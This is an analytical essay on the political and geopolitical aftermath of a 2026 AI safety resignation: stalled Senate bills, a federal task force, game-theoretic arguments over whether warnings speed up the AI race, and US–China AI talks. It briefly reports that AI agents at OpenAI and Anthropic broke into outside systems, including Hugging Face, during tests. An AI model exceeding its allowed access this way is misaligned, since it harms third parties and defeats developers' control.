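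| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | Repeated his call for a "kill switch", a way for people to shut an AI system down | Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse |

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" five days before Coxon resigned, so the sponsors' concern did not begin with the resignation. Hawley and Blumenthal were also already interested in the subject, having proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023.

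Politicians may prefer to cite a break-in, even if an alarming post got their attention, because a break-in sounds like a more solid reason for a law. It is also better evidence. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. Critics who think the companies exaggerate their products' power to boost sales therefore have an outside victim's account to consider, whereas Coxon and Hubinger could offer only their judgement.

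The senators were also concerned with a somewhat different danger. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Coxon mainly feared that companies would build AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control.

### Why earlier resignations had less effect

Researchers had left laboratories over safety before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew roughly one million views in 48 hours. By 10 September, Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and about 150 times as many as Sharma's had drawn in those 48 hours. Lichtenberg, who compares the three, also finds that none of the earlier episodes brought so quick a response from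 both parties.

The three messages differed more than this comparison suggests. Leike's complaint about shiny products concerned one company's priorities, whereas Coxon said that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Sharma was vaguer than either, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from many connected crises. Readers could easily have missed that he was warning about AI, so his small audience is weak evidence of how they would have received a clear warning in February.

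Coxon's bluntness may therefore explain some of the difference, as Nate Soares would expect. But Hinton had warned plainly about AI after leaving Google in 2023, and he was far better known than Coxon, so something besides the wording must have changed.

Lichtenberg reports that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a later survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. A politician whose voters already resented the industry risked little by attacking it. This helps explain why Coxon found a receptive audience and Leike hadn't, but Sharma's warning arrived just as opinion was turning. It also doesn't explain why the bills dealt with audits and dangerous models,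 since voters were angry about electricity prices.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models about a week apart, according to PBS. Both announcements came after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's, so readers in September could picture an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. The break-ins are the best explanation for what legislators proposed, but they do not explain why a post published seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure drew a huge audience.

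Axios said Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, also found the colleagues' responses more shocking than the resignation. People could dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or unusually anxious, but that was harder when a senior researcher who was staying agreed.

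Unlike the other explanations, this one attributes much of what happened to public disclosure. It resembles Soares's prediction that if a few people inside a laboratory spoke out, others would feel free to do the same. The July statement may have helped. Coxon, Hubinger and Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, all signed it, so each could see that hundreds of colleagues had publicly expressed some concern. But none of them has said that the statement made it easier to speak in September, and Hubinger may have been willing to answer all along.

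Coxon's post may have spread widely by chance. A few popular accounts may have shared it early, or X's algorithm may have promoted it for reasons unrelated to its content. An availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more credible, could then have spread it further. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of spreading as widely as Coxon's post, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and people would afterwards look for something special in whichever one it was.

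These causes probably reinforced one another, and five cases are too few to separate them. A resignation and a plain warning were probably not enough on their own to produce this response, since Hinton resigned and gave a plain warning in 2023 without causing a similar reaction. Another researcher who resigned with the same message would therefore be unlikely to get 150 million views.

### A stalled bill and a federal task force

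For about a week after Coxon's post, the prospects for a law seemed good. Solender (2026) writes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals. Besides Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, these included the kill switch bill from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. Bernie Sanders was preparing to introduce a ban on superintelligence and a broader pause in AI development, and planned to have Hinton brief senators in private. Representative Ro Khanna wanted certification of new models, a new federal agency and criminal liability for companies.

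The attention also helped people with other aims. Solender's list of new bipartisan efforts includes a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus's founders wanted a federal framework for AI and more influence for those businesses in writing it.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes what the Senate negotiators wanted by 14 September. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. It is unclear whether the senators strengthened the draft after Coxon's post, because they hadn't published an earlier version. Comparing drafts from before and after 8 September would give much better evidence of his influence than counting the senators who commented on his post.

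The talks ran into trouble almost at once:

- 11 September: Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public.
- 13 September: Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". He had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections.
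- 14 September: President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.
- 16 September: the chance to pass a law before the elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.
- 29 September: Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the elections.

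Anthropic became another obstacle, though in July its chief executive had asked the government to help build tools for slowing the whole industry. By early December the three senators had come close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, orders that could be used to stop the company's own models. Its leaked draft from October would also have made it hard for the department to block a model.

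Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now". In John Kingdon's terms, officials recognised the problem and had proposals ready, but the political will was missing. Coxon's post and the replies to it drew more attention to the problem, but they could not give Congress more time to legislate, settle the dispute over state laws or persuade the president. The warning also came eight weeks before an election, when members of Congress were about to leave Washington to campaign.

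The attention hasn't entirely faded. On 19 November, members of Congress formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). However, any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

LaCasse reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had recently signed two further laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement from the bill he vetoed in 2024. The legislature's session ended in late August, so it passed both bills before Coxon resigned.

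Trump's position was less fixed than his "HOAX" post suggested. On 23 September Thune said that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). On 4 October Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, October 2026, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026), he told reporters in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

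The task force came less than four weeks after Coxon's post, so the post may have influenced it. But the White House had started work on the subject before he resigned. In August it had described a voluntary security framework for AI models to a handful of companies, and more than two dozen campaigners later asked it to publish the details. The break-ins also gave Trump's advisers a reason to act even if they did not believe forecasts of extinction.

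According to a Newsquawk headline, the task force agreed in early December to an end-of-month deadline for frontier laboratories to hire outside safety auditors, and the companies committed to dates for setting up internal controls. Congress has passed no law requiring either step. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois becomes the first state to require annual audits.

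## Whether warnings slow the race to build AI or speed it up

The laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools to slow AI development because they thought no company or country would slow down alone. But a warning like theirs could also lead competitors to speed up. Saying that AI may soon overpower humanity implies that it may soon be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners will want that power before a rival gets it. Investors may fund AI development, a founder may start a laboratory that promises to be more careful, and a defence ministry may start its own programme. Holden Karnofsky feared something like this in 2023, when he wrote that people may grasp how powerful AI could be without grasping the danger.

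The worry that warnings speed up the race to build AI doesn't depend on the marketing argument's assumption that companies gain from frightening people. A sincere professor with nothing to sell could also start a race by warning about AI.

### A game with two builders

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The scores below are invented, and A's score comes first in each pair.

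| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if A expects B to build, A builds too, because it scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected score is 4p for holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, for building. Holding back is the better choice for A only if p is above one half.

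Game theorists call a race an assurance game if each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Trust can be enough to produce restraint in such a game. Axios described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape because each side does better by building no matter what the other does, so somebody has to punish the side that builds.

A warning can change the scores or A's expectations:

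- Danger: A becomes convinced that building harms everyone, whoever does it. Take one point from both countries in every outcome where anyone builds. A will now hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.
- Power: A hears mainly that the winner will dominate the world, so its score for building alone rises from 3 to 5. A now builds even if it is certain that B will hold back. If B hears the same thing and its score rises too, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.
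- Expectations: the scores stay the same, but A learns that B's leaders are frightened too. If p rises from 40% to 60%, A switches from building to holding back. If A instead hears that B's generals are excited, p falls.

If country A believes that AI is both dangerous and powerful, it scores 4 by building alone (5 − 1), the same as it gets from mutual restraint. Any doubt that country B will hold back is then enough to make A build. Even a true warning that A fully believes can therefore fail to produce restraint.

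The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. The economist Noah Smith argued after Jacob Coxon's resignation that campaigners need to frighten China as well as American sceptics (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). If rival A learns of the danger but rival B doesn't, only A becomes more willing to hold back, and it has no new reason to trust B.

The real race to build AI has many developers, who can slow down a little or cheat in secret. The game can't show whether warnings have spread more fear of AI's danger or more desire for its power.

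### Three laboratories founded by worried people

The clearest evidence that warnings sped up AI dates from when the field was small enough for a few people's decisions to matter. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought the company in 2014.

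Fear of Google then helped create OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman published a warning about superhuman machine intelligence. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and promised to support regulation. OpenAI launched that December with pledges of $1 billion.

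Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public, along with others that show the same fear. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded him that they both worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create "an AGI dictatorship".

In May 2015, Altman reasoned as A does in the game when p is close to zero. The emails are good evidence because their writers didn't expect the public to read them. But Altman wanted Musk's money, and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, so Altman had a reason to choose an argument that Musk would like.

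In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account of that decision is credible because he helped make it. But he was also needling a critic who wanted OpenAI to stop, and his broader claim is harder to accept because it places Yudkowsky's influence above that of the Google engineers who published the design behind GPT models in 2017.

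Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. By then, three groups of people who feared AI had each started a laboratory, the second and third partly because they distrusted the one before. These founders also hired safety researchers and, in some cases, asked for regulation, which founders without such fears might not have done. Their fear probably meant that powerful AI was built sooner and by different people, but it is much harder to show that nobody would have built it otherwise, since Google had the money and staff to do so.

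### Governments that fear losing

J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the government could pause AI development, and he gave China as the reason. He feared that China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to the transcript in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He was weighing one catastrophe against another. In the game, this means giving a very low score to holding back while the other side builds, which raises the amount of trust he would need before agreeing to stop.

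Two days after Coxon's September 2026 post, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected its warning at a defence industry conference, saying it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He attributed the alarm to fear of data centres and fear of change, "coalesced in one well-written tweet", and said the free market and cooperation between companies and government could reduce the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) notes that Michael leads the department's effort to speed up military use of AI.

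Michael's remarks show that Coxon failed to slow the Pentagon, but not that Coxon sped it up. The programme was already well under way, and Michael did not treat the post as news of a powerful weapon.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably had a stronger effect on incentives. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the designation later that month (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). Other companies could conclude that setting limits loses customers, though the dispute was about contract terms, not extinction.

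Chinese media reported both the Anthropic researchers' fears and Michael's dismissal of them. Cowhig's blog post of translations, *2026* (2026), reproduces a Global Times report of 10 September on the fears, and a Chinese financial news agency published the dismissal within hours of Michael's speech (财联社's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026)). A Chinese official who read both would learn that American researchers were frightened and that the American military had no plans to slow down, and the official's estimate of p should depend mostly on the military's plans.

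The heads of AI companies also send mixed messages. In late July Altman discussed tools for pacing AI development with the White House, but according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, his main topic in meetings with the administration was a preview of what Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, could do. A Chinese model that anyone could download, Kimi K3, had just reached the frontier when Amodei called that same week for compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful models. Such controls could slow the race by slowing China's AI development, but China could reasonably take them as a sign that the United States means to win.

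Alex Zhao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project and warned officials that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Some people think warnings about AI have this same effect.

### Chinese and Western scientists

The best evidence that warnings encourage restraint begins with scientists who tried to change what each side in the race expects of the other. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, met with other researchers in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

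At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human help and approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their creators. Participants at later meetings in Venice and Shanghai called for ways to verify that developers were keeping to such limits, which a country would need before it could safely hold back.

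These statements show officials in each country that the other's leading scientists share the fear. That should raise p a little. But the scientists don't run the laboratories, and companies in both countries are now working towards AI that improves itself, one of the things the scientists wanted to forbid. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in China, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Pacing the Frontier* had already said much the same about the leading American companies.

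### What the Chinese Communist Party's journal published

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay discussed an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

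Sheehan's comparison covers the outlet and the wording, and doesn't mean that policy has changed. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. As the game shows, a government can fully believe the warnings and still build AI if it expects its rival to.

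Chinese officials had been using similar language for some time before the American warnings of September, so those warnings may not explain the essay that came ten weeks later. A national framework for AI safety published in September 2024 already mentioned systems that might try to seize control from humans. In January 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026) presented a conversation about superintelligence in People's Daily, the party's newspaper. Zeng Yi, the scientist interviewed, had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. His appearance in the newspaper is a more direct link between a public warning and Chinese official debate than anything connecting *Qiushi* to Coxon.

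Chinese media also published the views of foreign campaigners. In October the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, under a headline asking what people should do if AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). He argued that other countries have little reason to slow down if either the United States or China refuses to accept binding limits. He wanted the two to begin with shared limits on loss of control and malicious use, and a system for detecting and responding to incidents. He praised a new version of China's safety framework, published in September, for naming loss of control.

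### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The only source for much of their reported agreement on AI is one side's spoken account.

| Date in 2026 | Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements from both governments |
| 25–26 September | A channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
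| 10 November | Exchanging methods for testing models before release | A prepared speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said he expected it |
| 19 November | Keeping AI under human control | China's written account, as something Xi said |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| 20 November | Human involvement in major military action | A television interview with Bessent |

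*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are almost word for word the same. However, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This difference shows why a single government's account isn't enough.

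Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that regular working contacts and crisis procedures could make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

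After the November meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, and Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military action without a human involved. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the countries "should" communicate more about its risks and keep it under human control. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

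This is weaker than what the two governments had already done. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The two countries had also held official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Coxon's post can't have started a process that was already two years old, though the warnings and the break-ins by AI agents may have helped revive it under a president who had shown little interest in AI safety.

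Neither government has promised to build more slowly. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use through overseas data centres. The rule on overseas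 data centres took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

A hotline can prevent an accident from becoming a war even if an arms race continues. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their combined nuclear stockpiles kept growing until the 1980s.

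### What would have happened without the warnings

Companies and states have strong reasons to build AI even if nobody mentions extinction. ChatGPT attracted tens of millions of users within weeks of its release in late 2022, and The New York Times reported that Google's managers soon declared a "code red". By the summer of 2026, according to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. AlphaGo's victories, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee called China's "Sputnik moment", were enough to start that effort.

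Most of the acceleration since 2022 can therefore be explained without warnings. Their influence is easiest to see before 2016, when AI offered little profit and a few frightened people could found a laboratory that would not otherwise have existed.

Better evidence would come from events that warn of AI's danger without demonstrating its power, or the reverse. Coxon's post announced no new product, so if warnings speed up the race, chip orders, hiring and military AI budgets should have risen faster than planned in the following months. Kimi K3 allows the opposite comparison, since it was a large advance in capability and not mainly a warning. Private records would be better still. A budget memo that cites a researcher's fear as a reason to hurry would be as revealing as Altman's email to Musk.

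Researchers could also run an experiment with defence officials in several countries. One group would read that AI may escape everyone's control, a second that it will give its owner a decisive advantage, a third both messages, and a fourth neither. Each official would then divide a fixed budget between building AI and negotiating limits on it. If officials who read both messages put more money into building than those who read neither, that would directly support the worry that warnings speed up the race.

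Restraint should also leave evidence. The strongest evidence would be a government or laboratory giving up something valuable, for example by delaying a training run in a way outsiders could verify. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training for a time. That pause followed an actual failure, which made the danger clearer to the company without offering any prospect of a new advantage over its rivals.
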